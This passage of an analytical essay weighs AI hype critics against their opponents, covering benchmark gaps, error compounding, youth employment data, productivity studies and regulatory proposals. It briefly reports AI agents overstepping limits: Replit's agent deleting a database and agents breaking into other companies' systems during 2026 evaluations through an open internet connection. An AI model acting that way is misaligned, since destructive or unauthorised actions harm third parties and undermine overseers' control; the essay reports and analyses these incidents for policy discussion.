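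METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR compares them to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do. This may explain much of the gap between METR's horizon of 27 hours and the results of OpenAI's agents, which finished fewer than half of the tasks of two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence at 80 per cent success. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data suggested and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on those estimates and on what each company counts as success, but the method alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

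### Compounding errors and repair

If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Critics often use arithmetic like this to argue that agents can't do long jobs, but agents do them, because a mistake in the middle of a job isn't always final. A programmer who mistypes a command gets an error message and tries again, and so does an agent. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, the share of steps left wrong falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent:

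0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

The agent makes mistakes as often as before, but it now finishes nine jobs in ten. If it catches only half of its mistakes, it finishes about 61 per cent of jobs. For long jobs, therefore, noticing errors can matter as much as avoiding them.

The Riemann proof is an extreme case. If each of its 17 million lines had independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, the proof would have had 17 such errors on average, and the chance of having none would have been about one in 24 million. No human or machine writes that accurately. The proof could be that long because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, however plausible it looks, so errors didn't accumulate.

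Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. An agent that sends a tactless email to a customer gets no error message, and Replit's agent couldn't repair its mistake by noticing that it had deleted the database. The formula for repair also holds only if the check is independent of the mistake. Often it isn't, because an agent that checks its own work may repeat the original error. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, presumably because a model that has misread a picture bases its reasoning on the misreading.

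### From a test score to a particular use

Raji's objection to the functionality assumption still applies to models that prove theorems. A score shows what a system did under test conditions, but an institution needs to know what the system will do with its own cases. OpenAI's results varied more than threefold between two kinds of work in a single company. A hospital would be unwise to infer how well a model would write its discharge letters from either figure, let alone from the model's ability to prove theorems. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's more open-ended tests were a welcome change, and he wasn't surprised that models did worse on them.

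The objection applies to bad scores too. An 86 per cent score on questions chosen because models had got them wrong doesn't prove that a model is unfit to sort an office's post, and a chatbot's false legal citation doesn't show that it can't translate a letter. Critics who cite a famous blunder as proof that the technology doesn't work make the same kind of inference as a vendor who cites a benchmark as proof that it does.

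High reliability is expensive to establish, which is partly why so few buyers have evidence of it. Suppose an agency will accept one wrong letter in 1,000. If the true error rate were exactly that, a test of 544 letters would still find no mistakes 58 per cent of the time (0.999⁵⁴⁴), so a clean result would show very little. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the agency would need about 3,000 letters without a single error, because

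0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The test letters would have to be typical of the agency's work, including the awkward ones, and someone who knew the right answers would have to mark them. The agency would also need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. Even after all that marking, an agency that passed the test and sends a million letters a year could still send up to 1,000 wrong ones annually.

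## Data on jobs, productivity and public attention

Few employers mark 3,000 letters before deciding whether to hire another junior clerk, but payroll records show what they decided. Researchers can use these records to test the critics' claim that AI makes jobs worse more often than it replaces them. Hanna also said in Cosmic Log's *How to hold the line against AI hype* (2025) that companies often use claims about what AI can do to justify layoffs.

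### Fewer young recruits in the United States

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and split them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. These figures show no mass displacement, which favours the critics.

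The picture is worse for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there would have been 110 in 2026 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. There were 89, a shortfall of

1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19 per cent

By the same measure the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

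Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from young people leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude to tell the two groups apart. The drop in hiring counts against the critics, at least for beginners. "AI is not going to take your job" may be good advice for someone who has a job, but it doesn't help graduates if employers are hiring fewer of them.

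AI may not have caused all of the employment gap for young workers. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when technology firms are excluded. Other objections are harder to answer. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and some of the occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, traces that difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. They don't claim to have measured what AI caused. Still, it isn't obvious why interest rates or remote work would hit young workers hardest in just those jobs where people hand tasks over to AI.

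### What other countries found

The Banque de France published a similar study, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in October 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28 per cent from their November 2022 level in the most exposed occupations, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed jobs. But young people were also leaving those jobs less often. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the least exposed jobs.

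Hiring can fall sharply without shrinking the workforce much if departures fall too. Suppose an occupation exposed to AI employs 1,000 young people, and that 200 used to join and 200 to leave each year. If hires fall by 28 per cent and departures by 23 per cent, 144 join and 154 leave, so the occupation shrinks by only 1 per cent a year. Some of the fall in hiring may not reflect lost jobs, because each person who stays put instead of moving to a rival firm reduces both hires and departures by one. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. The French data therefore support the critics on total jobs but count against them on openings for young people, though less strongly than the American data do.

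Canadian evidence points to causes other than AI. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Mehdi and Frenette couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. In November 2026 the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. According to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, almost 90 per cent of Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment.

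The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while people already in those occupations lost or left their jobs at about the same rate as everyone else. This resembles the American pattern, but the bank was explaining a rise in unemployment risk since 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release.

Any effect of generative AI on jobs should appear early in Norway, where 35 per cent of workers used it at work in 2025, compared with a European Union average of 15 per cent. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that young workers were especially vulnerable. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people were finding it harder to get jobs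 exposed to AI while employment of older workers rose, though it attributes the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. Because the findings from these neighbouring countries differ so much, nobody can yet say how much of the American gap AI explains.

### Whether the remaining jobs got worse

The critics' main claim is about the quality of work, which these studies barely measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, which is some evidence against a general fall in exposed workers' earnings. But base pay leaves out bonuses, and it doesn't reveal whether workers now spend their days correcting a machine's mistakes. The ADP sample also includes only full-time employees. If a firm lays off a writer and rehires her as a gig worker, as Hanna describes, she appears in the data as a lost job. Some of what looks like replacement could therefore be the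 degradation of work that the critics predicted.

Translators would be a good test, because Bender says they now get offers to correct machine translations for less money. The French study ranks interpreters and translators among the most exposed occupations, along with word-processing operators and journalists. But it counts permanent contracts, so a freelance translator whose rate per word halved wouldn't appear in it. Without a study that follows the same translators for several years, nobody can tell whether Bender's example is typical.

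Hanna's claim about excuses has some official support. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), notes that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. It describes AI's net effect on employment as still uncertain.

### Productivity gains

If AI is oversold, its productivity gains should be disappointing, and early studies found that they were. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard examined about 25,000 Danish workers in 7,000 workplaces. People who used AI saved 3 per cent of their time on average, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, according to the show notes for an interview with Bender and Hanna on the radio programme Techtonic (2025). Only 3 to 7 per cent of the gain reached their pay. For a worker on €40,000 a year, that would be €36 to €84 of a €1,200 gain.

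In a trial METR published that July, sixteen experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well took 19 per cent longer on tasks for which they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR couldn't get a reliable estimate.

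Both results favoured the critics when they were published, but they concern old tools. The programmers in METR's study used models from early 2025, whose time horizons were a small fraction of those in late 2026. The programmers also misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to be careful with any survey that asks people whether AI has made them more productive.

The best recent survey covers some 7,000 French firms, which the Banque de France questioned between late February and early April. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 per cent of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly as an experiment or to a limited extent. Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026) adds that only 31 per cent of the users reported productivity gains, or about one firm in five overall. The most common obstacle, named by 38 per cent, was a lack of uses for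 the technology, not unreliability as such.

This favours the critics for now, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view at least as well, since they expect institutions to adapt slowly. The firms expected larger gains within three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. They didn't expect their selling prices to fall much, so customers may see little of the benefit.

In computer programming, by contrast, employment had started to fall over the previous two years in France and the United States while value added was rising, according to INSEE (2026), the French statistics office. A boom in spending on AI could account for part of that, but the result counts against a general prediction that AI will disappoint, and it comes from the industry where the models are strongest and the work is easiest to check. INSEE also thinks the adjustment is likely to fall on young people entering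 the labour market.

### Whether extinction talk distracts the public

Critics complain that extinction warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

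Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed those ratings. An asterisk marks changes that were still statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
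|---|---|---|---|
| **AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5)** | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| **AI can cause present harms (1 to 5)** | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| **Present harms are likely (1 to 10)** | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| **Present harms would matter (1 to 10)** | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these figures suggests that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In May, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. The result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not appear in the larger experiment a month later. In February, the catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. This is consistent with the claim in the title of a forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

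The same people also worried about both present and existential harms. Whatever they had read, they rated present harms as more likely and thought the two would matter about equally if they happened. Other evidence suggests that warnings about extinction do not hold the public's attention well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. In France, 62 per cent of people in a 2025 survey cited by DG Trésor thought AI put jobs at risk. The evidence on ordinary readers therefore counts against the critics' prediction, though the message test supports their advice to talk about concrete harms.

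### Legislators, newsrooms and funders

The critics can reply that dangers compete for attention in newspapers and parliaments, not in the minds of the public. A survey participant can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. Hoes and Gilardi tested a single set of headlines, and their ratings did not require participants to choose between dangers.

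*Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs risks, notes that the risk of human extinction from AI came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By then, the journal Nature had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". These discussions don't show that the same officials would otherwise have spent the time on benefit claimants or data workers.

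*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. These issues were security risks such as cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, which only partly match the critics' list. The Lords didn't rule out catastrophe. The American state laws that Brookings described show that warnings of catastrophe haven't stopped lawmakers from acting on present harms. The warnings may have slowed lawmakers down, but the laws that passed can't show whether they did.

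The article on the Global Digital Compact argues that neither talk of utopia and doom nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI could do to poorer countries. It points to the misinformation wars that Kenya went through before language models existed. If it is right, either side of the debate could distract a legislator in London from what happens in Kenya.

The critics' claim that talk of extinction displaces attention to present harms is more likely to be true of newsrooms. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines to support their remark that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential themes. But those stories could have replaced stories about new gadgets as easily as stories about wrongful arrests. A researcher could test this by counting articles on welfare algorithms and facial recognition in the same newspapers for a few months before and after the extinction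 statement of May 2023. For funders, a researcher could count grants and check whether the donors who paid for work on extinction had previously paid for anything else.

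## The policies that follow from the framing

The critics mostly want rules about the sale and use of particular products. The hypothetical fraud detector gives a rough way to compare their proposals. A policy can reduce the number of claims the system processes, its error rate, or the share of errors that staff let through, or it can change who pays for the errors.

### Proof before use

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, published a policy framework in August 2023 with two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and EPIC. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance* argues that governments should start by enforcing existing laws, that any new rules should be simple to administer, and that companies should have to prove at every stage that their systems aren't harmful. According to PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same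 Thing as No Regulation*, the groups took drug approval as their model, because a drug company has to do its research before it can sell anything. They didn't want underfunded agencies or injured users to have to prove harm afterwards.

Such a rule should lower the error rate before the system handles a million cases. Ontario's AI scribes, which invented referrals during testing, would have had to improve before any doctor used them. But "not harmful" is a difficult standard for software that decides claims, since any such system will wrongly refuse somebody. A workable rule would have to specify a tolerable error rate, and lower rates take more testing to prove. The agency that needed about 3,000 flawless test letters to show an error rate below one in 1,000 would need about 30,000 to show one below one in 10,000.

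Raji and colleagues suggest some steps that need no new law. A public body can write performance requirements into its contracts. Before anyone uses a system, its developers can list how each part could fail and what would follow, as the aerospace industry does. Industry bodies can set standards and certify products against them. But Raji and colleagues call self-regulation "far from adequate" because a company that checks its own products has a conflict of interest. They also note that companies rarely share the results of internal audits, and an audit protects the public only if someone outside the company can read it and act on it.

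### Laws that already exist

Regulators can act more easily against a product that doesn't work than against one that is unfair. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," Raji and colleagues write. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone believed it. An advertisement for software that supposedly detects criminality in faces should be a simple case. The FTC can also act against a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. In 2023 it used this power to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, alleging that the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

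The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence under these powers, but it can get a court order to stop the practice. Its settlements usually let it monitor the company and seek fines for later violations. Facebook paid $5 billion for breaching such a settlement. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why anyone should panic about AI when governments could use existing laws.

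Warranty law requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose, and for the buyer's particular purpose if the seller knew of it and the buyer relied on the seller's judgement. This gives vendors a reason not to oversell, but the compensation is roughly the value of the sale and goes mainly to the buyer. Under warranty law alone, Michigan might have recovered some of the $47 million it spent on MiDAS, but the people it falsely accused would probably have received nothing.

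Under products liability law, an injured person can sue the maker of a defective product without having bought it. Raji and colleagues reported in 2022 that defective software had never led to a products liability verdict in the United States. Courts weren't sure that software was a "product", and most of the losses were financial, which courts preferred to handle under contract law. Judges also have trouble deciding how much testing is enough, because no one can guarantee that complex code has no bugs. Raji and colleagues answer that a system that can't do its basic job should never have gone on sale, and that courts increasingly accept a malfunction as evidence of a defect. A new European Union directive counts software as a product if it is put on the market after 9 December 2026, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a benefit wrongly withheld.

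Liability could change a buyer's decision even if it didn't cover all the damage. The hospital chain that replaced its radiologists came out ahead because it bore only a fifth of the damage from the extra mistakes. If the law made it bear more than a quarter, replacing them would lose money.

Raji and colleagues count the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature. But an appeal corrects only the errors that people contest. Suppose a third of the 39,600 honest claimants penalised in the fraud example appealed, and nine in ten of those won. The other 27,720 would still be wrongly penalised. The agency would protect more people by suspending each penalty until it had produced evidence, since most of them would then be safe without having to do anything.

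### Disclosure, labour and bans

Bender and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors asked in 2023 for rules that would make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media and require developers to document and disclose their training data. Labels would let readers know that no author vouches for the text. Published training data would let outsiders check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test, which Bender and Hanna complained they couldn't do for GPT-4. Labels help most when text has been separated from its source. They wouldn't have helped Steven Schwartz, who knew that the court cases he cited came from ChatGPT.

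The same authors wanted an end to exploitative labour practices, and Bender and Hanna have made workers' power central to their case. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes them disclose when material they give writers was generated by it. If a contract stopped the hospital chain from dismissing its radiologists, the chain would lose the saving in pay and would buy the software only if it improved the diagnoses. The experienced staff would also remain to catch mistakes. Such a contract does less for beginners, because an employer can honour it without hiring anyone new.

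AI Now and its partners also proposed outright bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and remote biometric identification, as CyberScoop reported. A regulator can enforce a ban without measuring an error rate. The first two bans fit the argument from brittleness, since Raji and colleagues doubt that such systems could ever work. The case for banning remote identification has to rest on the power it gives those who use it, because a camera that recognised every face in a crowd correctly would lead to fewer false arrests but be a much better tool for surveillance. The EU has prohibited some uses of all three since February 2025.

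### A human in charge

Legislators often require a human to oversee an automated system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, welfare and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Two competent people must normally confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it.

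Article 14 was due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone this date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 addresses the right problem, but making overseers aware of it is a weak remedy. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. A provider could meet much of the article with a clear screen, a warning and a stop button, without knowing what share of errors the overseers catch. A stricter rule would require the organisation to plant errors in its own caseload and report the share that staff found. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered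 Robodebt's averaging.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that a person be free to overrule the algorithm, and some called for "meaningful" human involvement. The research he reviewed suggested that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

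Green thought this made the policies harmful as well as ineffective. An agency that promises human review can feel justified in adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm. The policies would also give legal backing to Elish's moral crumple zone, because the vendor can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

He proposed moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for a decision would first have to justify using one at all, and show by experiment that its plan for human oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed the justification and approved.

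The fraud example separates two parts of Green's objection. Staff who overturn only a fifth of the false flags still save 9,900 honest people from a penalty, so removing them while keeping the software would do harm. But if the agency bought the software only because it could promise a human check, that promise helped to cause the other 39,600 penalties. A study of policy texts can't show how often this happens. In a related loophole, an organisation might avoid the EU's data protection rule on decisions "based solely on automated processing" by adding a nominal reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

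Green's second step depends on officials telling the truth. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt after an official misled another department about it, and Dutch ministers defended their system to parliament for years. A published justification with test results would at least have let outsiders challenge Robodebt's averaging before anyone received a debt notice.

### Critics who object to AI that works

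Most of these policies would allow a product that passed its tests. Some critics would still oppose it, and by late 2026 they were saying so more plainly.

*Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), which Green wrote with lead author Shreya Chowdhary, argues that hype does harm whether or not it is accurate. Hype helps the industry concentrate power and money, spread AI into every sector and keep the public from deciding the technology's direction. The paper therefore holds that the usual remedy, teaching people what AI can and can't do, isn't enough. It argues that opponents should instead undermine the credibility of the people who promote AI and organise to demand an alternative.

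This is a serious challenge to the FTC approach, because a company can entrench itself with true claims. It also fits the experiments in which changing a system's description did little to change people's trust. But a movement that stops asking whether a claim is accurate gives up its best way of persuading people who don't already share its politics. It may also oppose a tool that would have helped them.

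In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney (2026) reject the idea that careful individuals can use chatbots responsibly. They say people who defend such use end up "carrying water" for companies they know to be harmful. They also ask how users who say they verify every output and aren't losing their skills could know that they are safe. This is a good question, since the pathologists who relied most on the AI's estimates were also more confident in their answers. Users can find out by having someone else check a sample of their work.

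They don't want people to refuse every tool. They call optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into text, useful for research and journalism, but object to using it to defend "genAI" in general. They advise people to stop treating everything sold as AI as one technology, then ask what need a tool meets, how else one could meet it, and what evidence there is that the tool works. Raji could accept all of that, but she would have more trouble with their claim that the scientific achievements credited to AI are mostly a product of hype-filled news coverage. They published that claim in August 2026, three months before the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

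Refusal protects people from errors in tools they would have used themselves, as when a school turns down a chatbot, but not from errors in tools that others use on them. A benefit claimant can't turn down the agency's fraud detector, and a company can't refuse to be the target of somebody else's AI agent.

### Licences, testing and pauses

People who fear superintelligence mostly want rules for the most capable models, regardless of how they are used. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals before the US Congress. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used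 them. The commerce secretary could block a release. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models gained capability and require human oversight of AI research.

Several parts of this programme would suit the critics. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists mandatory incident reports and civil penalties, and describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states could exceed. Hashim and colleagues add that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Stochastic Parrots authors made a similar request in 2023, asking that companies be held responsible for their products' outputs. AI Now's framework from the same year applied its drug-approval approach to large AI models, which comes close to licensing them.

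The campaigners' demands overlap too. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Future of Life Institute joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen in asking for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. In June, AI Now had signed a letter that made this last demand in opposing the Great American AI Act. The copy published by Check My Ads reads, "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." According to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the signatories still saw value in the bill's transparency rules for the largest developers and its funding for worker training.

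The two groups would still want different things from an audit. An auditor working for a hospital would check how often a model's discharge letters are wrong, while one worried about superintelligence would check whether the model can break into a network or hide what it is doing. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but the hospital would learn little from such an audit. It might even make the functionality assumption again, by taking a federal licence as proof that the model was fit to write its letters.

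### A bill about data centres

The programmes differ most over what the government should do about the industry's growth. Late in 2026 Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, called it a major boost for the AI boom. Supporters say it will make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Martin Heinrich, a sponsor of the act, estimates that these data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy.

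AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026), issued six days before the Senate vote, calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It says BAAJA overrides the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have to hold technology companies to account, and speeds up construction in exchange for "token" protection for electricity customers. The $3.5 billion a year that Heinrich estimates would be more than a token if the figure is right, but Heinrich is a sponsor of the bill, and customers would benefit only as far as the money lowered their bills. The objection about local powers is harder to answer with money, because a town that doesn't want a data centre may still not want one if it is paid.

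None of the three safety bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, deals with this complaint. A company could pass every test in the SAFE AI Act and then use BAAJA to build faster. Bender and Hanna made this connection in November on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. According to the notes for the episode, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), voters had rejected the data-centre expansion, and leading Democrats responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to what the notes call "AI safety" grifters.

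People who fear superintelligence would also oppose BAAJA, because more data centres mean more computing power for training, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. People who think AI is oversold would oppose the bill for nearly the opposite reason, because the public could be left with power lines built for customers who went bankrupt.

In its statement, AI Now praises candidates who want moratoria on data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Both a building moratorium and a training pause would slow the industry, but companies could still train a dangerous model in existing data centres under the moratorium, and benefits offices could keep using their existing chatbots under the pause.

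### Gaps in both sets of rules

The critics' policies mostly apply once somebody has sold or used a product. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were taking tests, so there was no advertisement for the FTC to challenge, no buyer with a warranty and no decision to appeal. Requiring proof that a product works would not help either, because a model that can break into a well-defended network already meets that standard. AI Now's staff addressed the break-ins in comments to newspapers that autumn. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Boyan Milanov blamed companies for neglecting standard cybersecurity, and Heidy Khlaaf pointed to established methods of risk assessment. Following those methods would have meant closing the open internet connection. They also require an estimate of how bad the worst failure could be, and the critics and their opponents disagree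 most about that.

Liability has a limit as well, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a firm worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 5 per cent of it, so even the strictest liability law would leave it with too little reason to be careful. A rule that blocks the release in advance doesn't depend on what the company can pay.

Rules based on capability miss most of the harm that official inquiries have documented. In 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said in its *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI* that OpenAI asks for regulation of general intelligence or of models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". MiDAS, the Dutch risk model and New York's chatbot would all have fallen far below any such threshold.

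| | Rules for products in use | Rules for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| **Idaho's Medicaid formula** | Appeals and disclosure would have exposed it sooner | Don't apply |
| **Robodebt** | Product tests would miss it, but working appeals could have stopped it | Don't apply |
| **Ontario's AI scribes** | Proof before purchase would have kept the worst out | Apply to the underlying model at most |
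| **Break-ins during tests** | Apply only afterwards, through liability | Incident reports and containment rules apply |
| **A dangerous model used only by its developer** | Don't apply | The SAFE AI Act would require a test first |

Capability rules also have practical problems. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of progress. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, time horizons would grow 32-fold by then (18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings). Testing for dangerous abilities can also be dangerous. The 2026 break-ins happened during the kind of evaluations these bills would make compulsory, so a law that requires more of them needs to specify who checks that each test is sealed.
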